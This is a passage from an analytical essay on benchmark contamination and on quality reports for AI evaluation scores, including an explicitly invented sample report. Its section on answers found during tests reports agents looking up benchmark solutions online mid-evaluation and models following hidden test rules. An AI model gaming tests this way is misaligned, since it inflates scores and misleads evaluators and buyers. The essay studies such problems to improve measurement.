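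A statistician might answer that leakage is ordinary measurement error. The bias *c*(*m* − *p*) has the same form as the bias from wrong answer keys, and it affects the gap between two models in the same way as any other bias. Eurostat's definition of accuracy covers bias from any cause, so an evaluator could report leakage under accuracy.

Error from leakage is much harder to estimate than error from wrong answer keys, although the arithmetic is the same. Experts can check the keys for a sample of items once and apply the result to every model. Leakage depends on the model as well as the test, so the evaluator needs a new estimate for each model. The best evidence is in the training data, which usually only the developer can inspect, and the developer benefits from the error. Leakage also tends to grow as copies of the test spread, whereas wrong keys become rarer as people correct them.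 An evaluator's account of a test's accuracy could therefore be correct when published and wrong for models released a year later, even if nobody had changed the test.

Surveys offer a partial precedent. Many labour force surveys interview the same household several times, and earlier interviews may change how people answer. For instance, they may have learned that a "yes" to one question leads to ten more. Statisticians call this panel conditioning. Because new households join as others leave, a statistical office can estimate the effect by comparing first-time and experienced respondents in the same month.

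So statisticians know how to handle an instrument that changes what it measures. But the interviews affect only the households in the sample, and the office can always draw new ones from the rest of the country. An evaluator who learns that a model has seen the test usually has no unexposed copy of the model, and has to replace the questions instead. Singh had unexposed copies only because Singh had trained them.

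Teaching to the test is a closer analogy, because schools have a stake in examination results as developers do in benchmark scores. Teachers who can predict the questions may drill their pupils in them, and marks then rise faster than understanding. Examination boards respond by writing a new paper every year and keeping it secret until the exam. They treat secrecy as part of a test's quality, but neither Brackstone's list nor the European one includes anything similar. The analogy probably understates the problem, since few pupils could memorise thousands of questions and answers.

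### The case against SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create, and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests, which usually lower scores, and leakage, which usually raises them.

To look for faulty tests, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the automatic tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a function's name, and so rejected working repairs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. Another 5.1% had other faults.

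The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked because o3 had trouble solving them. That is 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. These faults lower the scores of models that were not trained on the solutions, and they would be just as serious if nothing had leaked.

OpenAI tested for leakage by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem for up to 15 turns, using different approaches to draw out anything they had memorized. GPT-5 had the solutions, so a second model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash could give the new code and its line numbers from only a problem's identification number.

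This is strong evidence that the models, including OpenAI's own, had seen some of the material. But the announcement gives examples without the share of questions that leaked, so readers cannot estimate *c* or how much any score was inflated.

The best evidence that leakage affects scores comes from problems that had leaked and also had faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the automatic tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning named the software release that had introduced it. If GPT-5.2 had failed all 31, its score would have been 6.2 points lower. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, so leakage may have added less than that. Still, the faulty tests gave an advantage to models that had learned the original repair in training.

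OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's probes found some leakage there too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has since replaced SWE-bench Pro in its indices with DeepSWE, which Shi (2026) describes in a talk as 113 original tasks with no published solution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels that benchmark "Flawed".

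### Fresh copies of old tests

An evaluator who can't see the training data can still check for inflated scores by writing new items that match the old ones and testing the same models on both. If the two sets are equally hard, the expected gap in scores equals the bias, *c*(*m* − *p*); otherwise it also includes the difference in difficulty.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced the best-known example, GSM1k, a set of new questions written to match GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems. According to the summary in *Excess Separability* (2026), some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new questions, and models more likely to generate GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists some versions of Phi and Mistral among the models with larger drops.

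The leading models of the time showed little or no gap. This is weaker evidence than it seems that their training data contained no test questions, because a leak can add little to the score of a model that already solves nearly every question. If a model solves 95% of unseen questions and 99% of leaked ones, its score rises by only 2 points even when half the test has leaked.

Scores can also fall on a new test set when no questions have leaked. Researchers rebuilt the test sets of two standard image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. Differences between the old and new images explained most of the drop, even though developers had tuned their models against the old test sets for years.

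Evaluators therefore need to check that the old and new items are equally hard. *Excess Separability* proposes training a simple program to tell the two sets apart using only superficial features. If the program does no better than guessing, the items match at least on those features. Evaluators can also test a model that has certainly seen neither set. If that model scores 3 points lower on the new items than on the old ones, and a suspect model scores 10 points lower, leakage or overfitting might explain the other 7 points.

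People can also serve as the comparison. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is a newer version of BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure facts on the web. All 335 of its questions depend on facts published in the 90 days before it was built. Human searchers needed about as much effort as on the original, but agents scored 25 to 40 points lower. A model's rank on BrowseComp also did not reliably predict its rank on the new test.

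With search tools switched off, the best model still correctly answered 44.5% of a set of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts. This result does not measure leakage alone, because the model may have learned those answers from leaked items or from ordinary reading. The paper stresses that a model with broad knowledge could answer many such questions without any contamination. On the new test, every model scored below 2% without search. The drop shows that BrowseComp partly measures what models remember, which makes it less relevant to a buyer who needs an agent to find new information.

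DeepSWE now has a modified version too, MaxxBench by Lo and Lo, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be harder, which the comparison can't rule out because it included no people and no model known to have been trained without the original tasks. The two drops are similar, so Kimi stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5.

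Some benchmark authors publish only some of their items from the start, so that results on the public and private items can be compared. *GIM* (2026), which tests tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, estimated the abilities of 47 model configurations separately from its public and private items, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.97. No model stood out as doing better on the public items. However, if every model had benefited equally from leaked items, the statistical method would probably have rated those items as easy, and the two sets of estimates would still have agreed. The result is therefore stronger evidence for comparisons between models than for the level of any score.

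*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well agents use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public half than on the private half. If the tasks were divided at random, this gap would have a standard error of about 3 points for a model that solves about 60% of them. But a public half that was easier by chance should help all models by a similar amount. On average, OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on the public half, Anthropic's 4.8 and open-source models 3.8. Using the public half instead of the private half to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's would therefore shift the average result by 3.6 points in OpenAI's favour. The paper describes the pattern as a signal for auditors, not evidence of contamination, because it rests on few models in groups of uneven size.

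### Models that recite the test

A fresh copy shows how much the score changes, but not why. Other methods look for signs that a model has seen particular items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does this for four base models, which have completed only the first and largest stage of training and continue whatever text they receive. Evaluators usually give such a model a few solved examples and then a question. The researchers let the models keep writing after answering and checked whether they produced other items from the same test.

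An item counted as leaked only if the question, any options or context, and the reference answer all matched the original. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, one model even reproduced a spelling mistake. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every recited item marked wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval items recited | Average score | Average with recited items marked wrong |
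|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

This adjustment drops ERNIE from first place to last. But it overcorrects, because it assumes that a model could not have solved any item it has seen. In the formula, it sets *m* to zero, so the expected result is (1 − *c*)*p*, which is less than *p*. Dividing by 1 − *c*, which amounts to scoring only the items that the model did not recite, would fix this.

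ERNIE recited 80.1% of GSM8K, and marking those items wrong cuts its score from 91.2% to 17.2%. But it answered about 86% (17.2/19.9) of the remaining items correctly, which suggests that leakage added about 5 points to its score, not 74. The true effect may be larger, since ERNIE could have learned some of the remaining items without reciting them word for word. The recitations prove that much of the test was in ERNIE's training data, but not that ERNIE is the weakest of the four models.

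The method can also produce false matches. WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model given one can often produce the other. All four models appeared to recite between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, but the researchers did not treat these matches as signs of leakage.

Agents can reveal knowledge of a test's hidden rules. Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, Kimi K3.1 stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of the rules, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule, which is hard to explain as a good guess.

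*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports similar results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which stated possible hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. On a task asking for four-part harmony in the style of Bach, the model named all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. This example is less convincing because a model might already know the ranges from musical convention.

No detection method can prove that a model was not trained on test questions. A model may have learned an answer without being able to recite the question, and Singh notes that later stages of training can hide the signs detectors look for. A positive result is more informative than a negative one, although it does not show how much the leak changed the score.

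### Answers found during the test

When an agent looks up an answer, the evidence is much easier to find, because the harness can record every page the agent visits. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) examined the records of three Perplexity search agents. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, each agent came across a copy of the test on Hugging Face while answering about 3.4% of the questions.

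Questions that agents can find online may also be easier, so Han and colleagues reran those questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, the leak added about half a point to the overall score. That is small, but the paper notes that a 1% difference can change the ranking at the top of this benchmark. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the leak also distorted comparisons between companies.

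Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found far more exposure in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, which covers six medical benchmarks. Medical exam questions circulate on revision sites, forums and data repositories. The agent Tongyi Deep Research found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, one of the older tests. It answered 97.5% of questions correctly when it found the answer and 84.4% when it found only links to benchmark or exam sites. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, finding answers raised the score by about 3 points. Wang and colleagues put the largest inflation at 4%, on questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

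More capable agents may be better at finding answers. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI describe using an AI tool to search the centre's old test records. In at least 0.3% of the records for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the agent had succeeded by finding a solution online. Only o3 and GPT-5, two of the newer and stronger models in the records, had done this, so the bias was tiny but favoured models that were already ahead.

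Blocking websites helps only if the evaluator knows which ones to block. A fixed collection of documents is more reliable because every agent searches the same pages and the evaluator can remove the answers. It also makes comparisons fairer. Chen et al. (2026) found that a better search tool could in some cases double an agent's accuracy on the same documents, so agents with different tools are hard to compare. The drawback is that the results are less relevant to a buyer, whose agent will search the live web.

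### Private, dated and replaced items

Rewording a leaked test does little to remove the advantage of having seen it. In Singh's experiment, seeing the answers raised scores by an average of 6.3 points on both the original tasks and paraphrased ones. When Singh also changed the structure of the data or the programming interface, the gain was still 4.1 points. OpenAI recommends protecting published items with passwords and adding canary strings, unique pieces of text that let developers find and delete a test from their training data. These measures barely reduce openness, but the strings work only if people who copy the items keep the strings in place and developers search for them.

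Keeping test items private gives stronger protection against leaks, but it prevents outsiders from checking the items. OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because the problems and tests were public. With a private test, users have to trust the evaluator that the answer keys are correct and that the items suit the ability the benchmark is named for. No second laboratory can run the test, which rules out mirror comparisons. Statistical offices face a similar problem with confidential records, and many let approved researchers examine them under supervision. A benchmark's owner could give auditors access in the same way.

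Private test questions can still leak. To test a model that only its developer hosts, the evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's computers. A developer can also learn something about the questions from the scores, by submitting hundreds of versions of a model and keeping whatever raises the score.

Stanford AIMS Lab describes a defence against this called the Ladder, devised by Blum and Hardt. The Ladder publishes a new score only when a submission beats the best one so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. If the best score is 70% and the margin is 2 points, a model that scores 71% and one that scores 40% both get back 70%. This protects the items well, but a buyer can't use the published scores to compare the two models. Even if the items stay completely secret, a developer can still train on the same kind of task.

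Dated items rely on timing instead of secrecy. A model cannot have learned an item written after its training ended, so the evaluator can publish everything once the test is over. But a newer model may have trained on items that an older model could not have seen, so a fair comparison can use only items written after both models finished training. The evaluator usually has to take the developer's word for when training ended.

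Scoring models only on clean items can leave few items. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items spread evenly over a year, and only those from the last two months are clean for both models. For a model that truly solves 60%, the standard error on those 83 items is 5.4 points. If 20% of the 500 items leaked and the model solves 95% of those, the full test has a root mean square error of 7.3 points, so the small clean test is more accurate. If only 9% had leaked, the full test's error would be about 3.8 points, and dropping the older items would increase the error.

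Relying on question dates also limits the subjects a test can cover. Recent earthquakes and sports results suit a test of web search, but a mathematics problem is harder to date because an old textbook may contain a very similar one. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) mentions a benchmark of unsolved scientific questions. Solutions to these questions cannot leak because none exist, but the evaluator also has no answer key.

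If the evaluator replaces items regularly, leaked items no longer help a model's score once they leave the test, and the evaluator can publish them for others to check. But each replacement is a break in series, so the evaluator has to link the new items to the old ones. If some models had seen the old items, their inflated scores distort the link. Stanford AIMS Lab adds that developers who see a new sample of items every few months gradually learn what kind of item to expect.

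An evaluator can replace only part of the test each time, as labour force surveys do with their households. The items that remain link the new version to earlier ones and allow a check for leakage. If a new model does much better on the older items than on the newest, and earlier models did not, the older items have probably leaked. This check needs many items. With 100 old and 100 new items, the gap for a model that solves 60% of each has a standard error of about 7 points, as large as the bias in the example with 20% leaked. With 500 of each, as in MCP-Atlas, the standard error falls to about 3 points, and a 7-point bias would usually be visible.

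## What a quality report for a benchmark score would contain

When evaluators replace leaked items, correct answer keys or change the scaffold, they affect what the score means, and readers can allow for this only if they know about it. Statistical offices put such information in a quality report. AI researchers and public bodies have proposed several documents with a similar purpose, which together cover most of the quality dimensions.

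### What the existing schemes cover

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) sets out 46 criteria for a good benchmark, drawn from the research literature and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. It scores 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 on each criterion, giving 5 points when a benchmark's developers mentioned an issue without dealing with it. Most of the benchmarks had no tests of statistical significance or no easy way to replicate the results. The criteria apply to the benchmark itself, not to any one model's score.

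*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a standard file format for individual scores and the public repository behind the Evaluation Cards audit. Each record covers who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used, and the score with its uncertainty. It can also include the model's answer to every item. Different people have reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on MMLU because they used different harnesses, and the repository keeps both results with their sources. Contributors can't overwrite a record, so they fix mistakes with a visible correction or retraction, much like an unplanned revision in official statistics.

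The format has a separate field for a piece of information only if somebody already reports it, most contributors consider it necessary, and others could be expected to supply it. Under that rule, the reasons for a trade-off could hardly get a field until evaluators started publishing them.

Evaluation Cards combine these records with information about the benchmarks and the models. Reuel and colleagues based the framework on 730 recommendations from 52 papers, and it includes a group of items on "contamination, gaming & awareness". The working tool covers only part of the framework. The researchers left out information that evaluators rarely publish, because they feared that requiring it would discourage people from using the cards.

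*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models, starting with tests of chemical and biological dangers. Some of its entries would be useful in any quality report. Under these entries, developers should state which result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether those staff disagreed.

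The US government's guidance is still less settled. NIST announced draft voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft's practices, which range from defining the purpose of a test to sharing item-level results and qualifying claims. According to Executive Gov, the draft also covers contamination through internet access.

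In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft in *Best Practice* (2026), its own guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance still linked to the draft's January version.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more force because developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though signing it is voluntary. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. According to the International Network, evaluations under it must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result comes from what the test was meant to vary or measure, and external validity means that it holds outside the test. Developers send their reports to the European Commission's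 AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

The table compares the main entries of each scheme with the statistical dimensions:

| Scheme | Status | Main dimensions covered | Trade-offs | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetterBench | Published 2024, with a website for new assessments | Relevance, accuracy, accessibility, interpretability | Discussed but not scored | Criteria for marking or encrypting items |
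| Evaluation Cards | Working tool, 2026 | Relevance, accuracy, accessibility, interpretability, cross-lab comparability | No group of items | A group of items |
| Every Eval Ever | Growing repository, over 200,000 results by May 2026 | Accessibility, interpretability; accuracy and dates where available | No main section | No main section |
| STREAM | Version 1, August 2025 | Relevance, accuracy, interpretability | No entry in the checklist | No entry in the checklist |
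| AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | Relevance, accuracy, accessibility, interpretability, comparability | Cost against uncertainty | Internet access during tests |
| International Network | Published July 2026 | Relevance, accuracy, comparability | Design trade-offs that affect construct validity | Advice on choosing benchmarks |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, July 2025 | Relevance and accuracy, through validity and reproducibility | Not one of the three required qualities | Would fall under internal validity |

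The schemes give timeliness the least attention. A reader could calculate a delay from the dates in Every Eval Ever, but few schemes treat delay as part of a score's quality.

The European handbook goes further than any of these schemes on trade-offs. Eurostat wants the quality report to describe each important trade-off, the decision, and the basis for it. The report should also note where staff decided without any analysis, and list the trade-offs that the office should have analysed but did not.

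The International Network comes closest to this. It tells evaluators to discuss a benchmark's "limitations and design trade-offs", though only as they affect construct validity. It also advises them to grade every model's answers the same way, but to decide how far to standardise prompts and settings based on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who follows this advice has already chosen between a common setup and the best setup for each model, and could record the reason in a sentence.

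BetterBench leaves some trade-offs out of its scoring because the right choice depends on the context. For instance, replacing items regularly reduces leakage but makes results harder to compare. That is a good reason not to award points for either choice, but evaluators can still report which one they made.

### A sample report

In the following example, the benchmark (ClerkBench), the models (K and L) and all the numbers are invented.

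| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Score | Model K solved 64% of the 400 tasks in ClerkBench version 2, averaged over three attempts per task. |
| Evaluator | An independent non-profit, funded by subscriptions from public offices. K's developer gave it free computing credit but did not see the result in advance. The evaluator tested one version of K. |
| Users and purpose | Public offices choosing a model for routine correspondence. All tasks are in English, and none involve legal appeals. The score does not estimate the most that K could do. |
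| Reference date | 1 September, when K became available. The scaffold is older. The first result came out after 30 days and the final one after 75. |
| Revision | The first result was 61%. The harness had cut off some long tasks, and repairing it added 3 points. |
| Random error | Standard error of 2.1 points for all tasks of this kind; 95% interval from 60% to 68%. K solved 208 tasks on every attempt, 96 on some attempts and 96 on none. |
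| Known bias | Experts checked 80 tasks at random and found 4 whose automatic tests rejected correct work. Faults at this rate would lower the score by about 3 points. |
| Rival model | Model L scored 59% with the same tasks, scaffold, token budget and grader. The gap of 5 points has a standard error of 2.0. |
| Developer's own score | 71%, on the 300 public tasks only, with its own scaffold and an undisclosed token budget. K scored 66% on those tasks here, so the choice of tasks explains 2 of the 7 points. The evaluator has not separated the causes of the other 5. |
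| Break in series | Version 2 added 100 private tasks to the 300 public ones in version 1. Four older models, two of them weak, scored 0.5 points lower on average with version 2. |
| Leakage | The 300 public tasks went online in March 2025, before K's training ended. The evaluator wrote the other 100 after K's release. K scored 66% on the public tasks and 58% on the new ones; L scored 60% and 56%. The four older models finished training before March 2025 and did 2 points better on the public tasks. K's developer has not said whether it searched its training data for the tasks. |
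| Trade-offs | The evaluator used one scaffold for every model because its users compare suppliers. In a trial on 100 tasks, K scored 4 points higher with its developer's scaffold. The evaluator kept the new tasks private without analysing how much this limits outside checks. It should also have analysed whether the limit of 500,000 tokens per task penalises models that reason at length. |
| Cost | $3,000 for 1,200 attempts, plus $8,000 for the experts' checks, which serve every model tested. |

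A buyer who saw only the two scores would probably choose K. The leakage entry weakens the case for K, because K leads L by 6 points on the public tasks but only 2 on the new ones. With 100 new tasks, that 2-point lead has a standard error of about 4 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

K also scored 8 points lower on the new tasks than on the public ones, a drop 6 points larger than the older models had. If leakage caused all of the extra drop, it raised K's score on the full test by 4.5 points (6 × 300/400), slightly more than the faulty tests lowered it. But the 8-point drop has a standard error of about 5 points, so leakage may have had little effect. Readers can't tell from the report how large the effect was, but they can see that adding more new tasks would help most.

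The counts under random error address a concern in Princeton University's comment on AI 800-2. An agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, even if both have the same score. An office could give its staff the kinds of task that K never solved, but it would have to check K's work on tasks like the 96 that K solved only sometimes. Three attempts per task are too few to sort tasks into these groups with much confidence.

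Most readers won't want all thirteen entries. The evaluator could publish a short user report with the score, its purpose, the error, the rival's score and the leakage entry, and keep the rest in a longer producer report, as statistical offices do. The exact prompts and settings could go into a record in the Every Eval Ever format. STREAM's entry on what would prove a conclusion wrong would also fit well in the quality report. For instance, the evaluator could say in advance that it will stop ranking K above L if K's lead disappears on the next 200 new tasks.

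### Professional independence and private testing

The principle of professional independence in the European Statistics Code of Practice requires that the head of a statistical office decide on methods and on the content and timing of releases. It also requires the office to publish its figures separately from political statements. An AI developer usually publishes a model's scores in the model's product announcement. It also chooses which benchmarks, settings and rival scores to include, so it can make its model look better than it is without reporting a false number. McCaslin and colleagues mention companies that compared their models with outdated scores for competitors.

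They also cite *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), in which Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena. The site's operator had let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model in private and then publish a score only for the version they launched. In the most striking case, Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's voting data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. The researchers wanted the operator to limit the number of private versions and stop developers from withdrawing scores.

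The operator, LMArena, disputed some of the study's figures and simulations. It said any developer was free to submit more models, and there was no point in showing scores for versions the public couldn't use. It was more open to changing how often each model appears in the votes. A few weeks before the study came out, LMArena had said it would update its rules, after Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one Meta released.

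Giving every developer the same opportunity to test many versions and publish the best makes the comparison fairer, but the published scores are still biased upward. Votes cast after the developer chooses a version reduce this bias. If the version's score is 10 points too high when it is chosen, and half the votes in the published score were cast later, the bias falls to about 5 points. A score based only on later votes does not have this bias.

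If the versions really differ, some of the winner's lead is real, because the developer has found a version that voters prefer. Readers still need to know how many versions the developer tested and how much of the data was collected before the developer chose the winner. Both numbers are easy to report, so the sample report gives the number of versions tested.

### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

The experts' checks in the sample report cost more than running the model. At $100 an hour and one hour per task, checking 80 tasks costs $8,000. If the evaluator tests 20 models on the same benchmark, the checks cost $400 per model. Writing new tasks to check for leakage is also expensive, and the evaluator will have to write more as those tasks age.

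Reporting the settings takes almost no effort, because the harness already records them. Batzner and colleagues provide software that converts the logs of three common harnesses into their format. Filling in forms by hand is a bigger problem. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists take a lot of effort, duplicate work between teams and have rarely caught on. Both groups therefore accept incomplete records. This makes it easier to take part, but it also helps to explain why nearly all the entries in the Evaluation Cards audit lacked a basic setting.

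Reports also tend to grow because every group of users has something to add. In its comment on AI 800-2, Princeton University proposed separate scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The European code sensibly limits the burden on survey respondents to what is proportionate to users' needs. By the same principle, a score that a regulator uses to approve a dangerous model justifies a full report, while a few lines may be enough for a minor leaderboard. The International Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

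Developers also have reasons to keep some details secret. A competitor could copy a scaffold, and a detailed account of a test for biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon. But Ghosh (2026) points out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinise or build on.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave dangerous details out of the public report but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. A developer could handle leakage the same way, by searching its training data for the test items and letting an outsider confirm the result without releasing the data. This depends on finding an outsider with enough staff and access to check properly. Even without one, readers can tell from an entry such as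 "undisclosed token budget" which comparisons to distrust.

Box-ticking may be harder to prevent. STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the test, so a developer could complete every entry for a poor evaluation. Steunebrink (2026) writes in *How to Create a Benchmark* that, two years after BetterBench, audits of agent benchmarks still often find contamination and missing statistical tests. This is only weak evidence against checklists, because nobody had to follow BetterBench's.

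The entry on trade-offs is especially easy to fill with empty phrases such as "We balanced accuracy and cost", which could appear in any report and which nobody could show to be false. The finding that K scored 4 points higher with its developer's scaffold can be checked, because another evaluator could repeat the trial. Eurostat also requires reports to list trade-offs that nobody analysed, which helps because the author then has to name specific gaps.

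Outsiders can check whether developers provide this kind of detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from the spring of 2025 with the STREAM standard, which did not exist when the reports were written. Such comparisons would give developers more reason to provide the detail if buyers and regulators used them.

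Evaluators should start by reporting the settings, the reference date, the number of versions tested and the reasons for the main choices. This takes perhaps an hour or two and would help readers judge many comparisons. Checking the answer keys and creating new items require a budget, which is easier to justify for benchmarks that many people rely on.

### Who should write the report

Developers have the exact settings and training data, but they have the strongest interest in a high score and often lack comparable results for other companies' models. A developer's report is therefore most useful for facts that others can check.

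Outside evaluators have less reason to favour one model, so they are better placed to report on accuracy and comparability and to explain the trade-offs to their users. But they often have little money and may depend on developers for early access or free computing credit. The sample report mentions the credit because of this possible dependence.

Public bodies can keep tests secret and examine confidential material, and they don't sell competing products. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme starts with models that process both images and text. But a government may want its own country's companies to do well, so its evaluators would need the same protection from political pressure as a statistical office.

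The work could be divided much as it is in Europe, where national offices write quality reports and Eurostat assesses them. The developer would supply the settings and search its training data for test questions, an outside evaluator would run the test and write the report, and a public body would maintain the template and audit a sample of reports. The leakage entry would be the hardest to complete, because outside evaluators can't make a developer search its training data, and NIST's guidance is voluntary. The EU's AI Office may be best placed to get this information, because it can demand information from developers under the AI Act.
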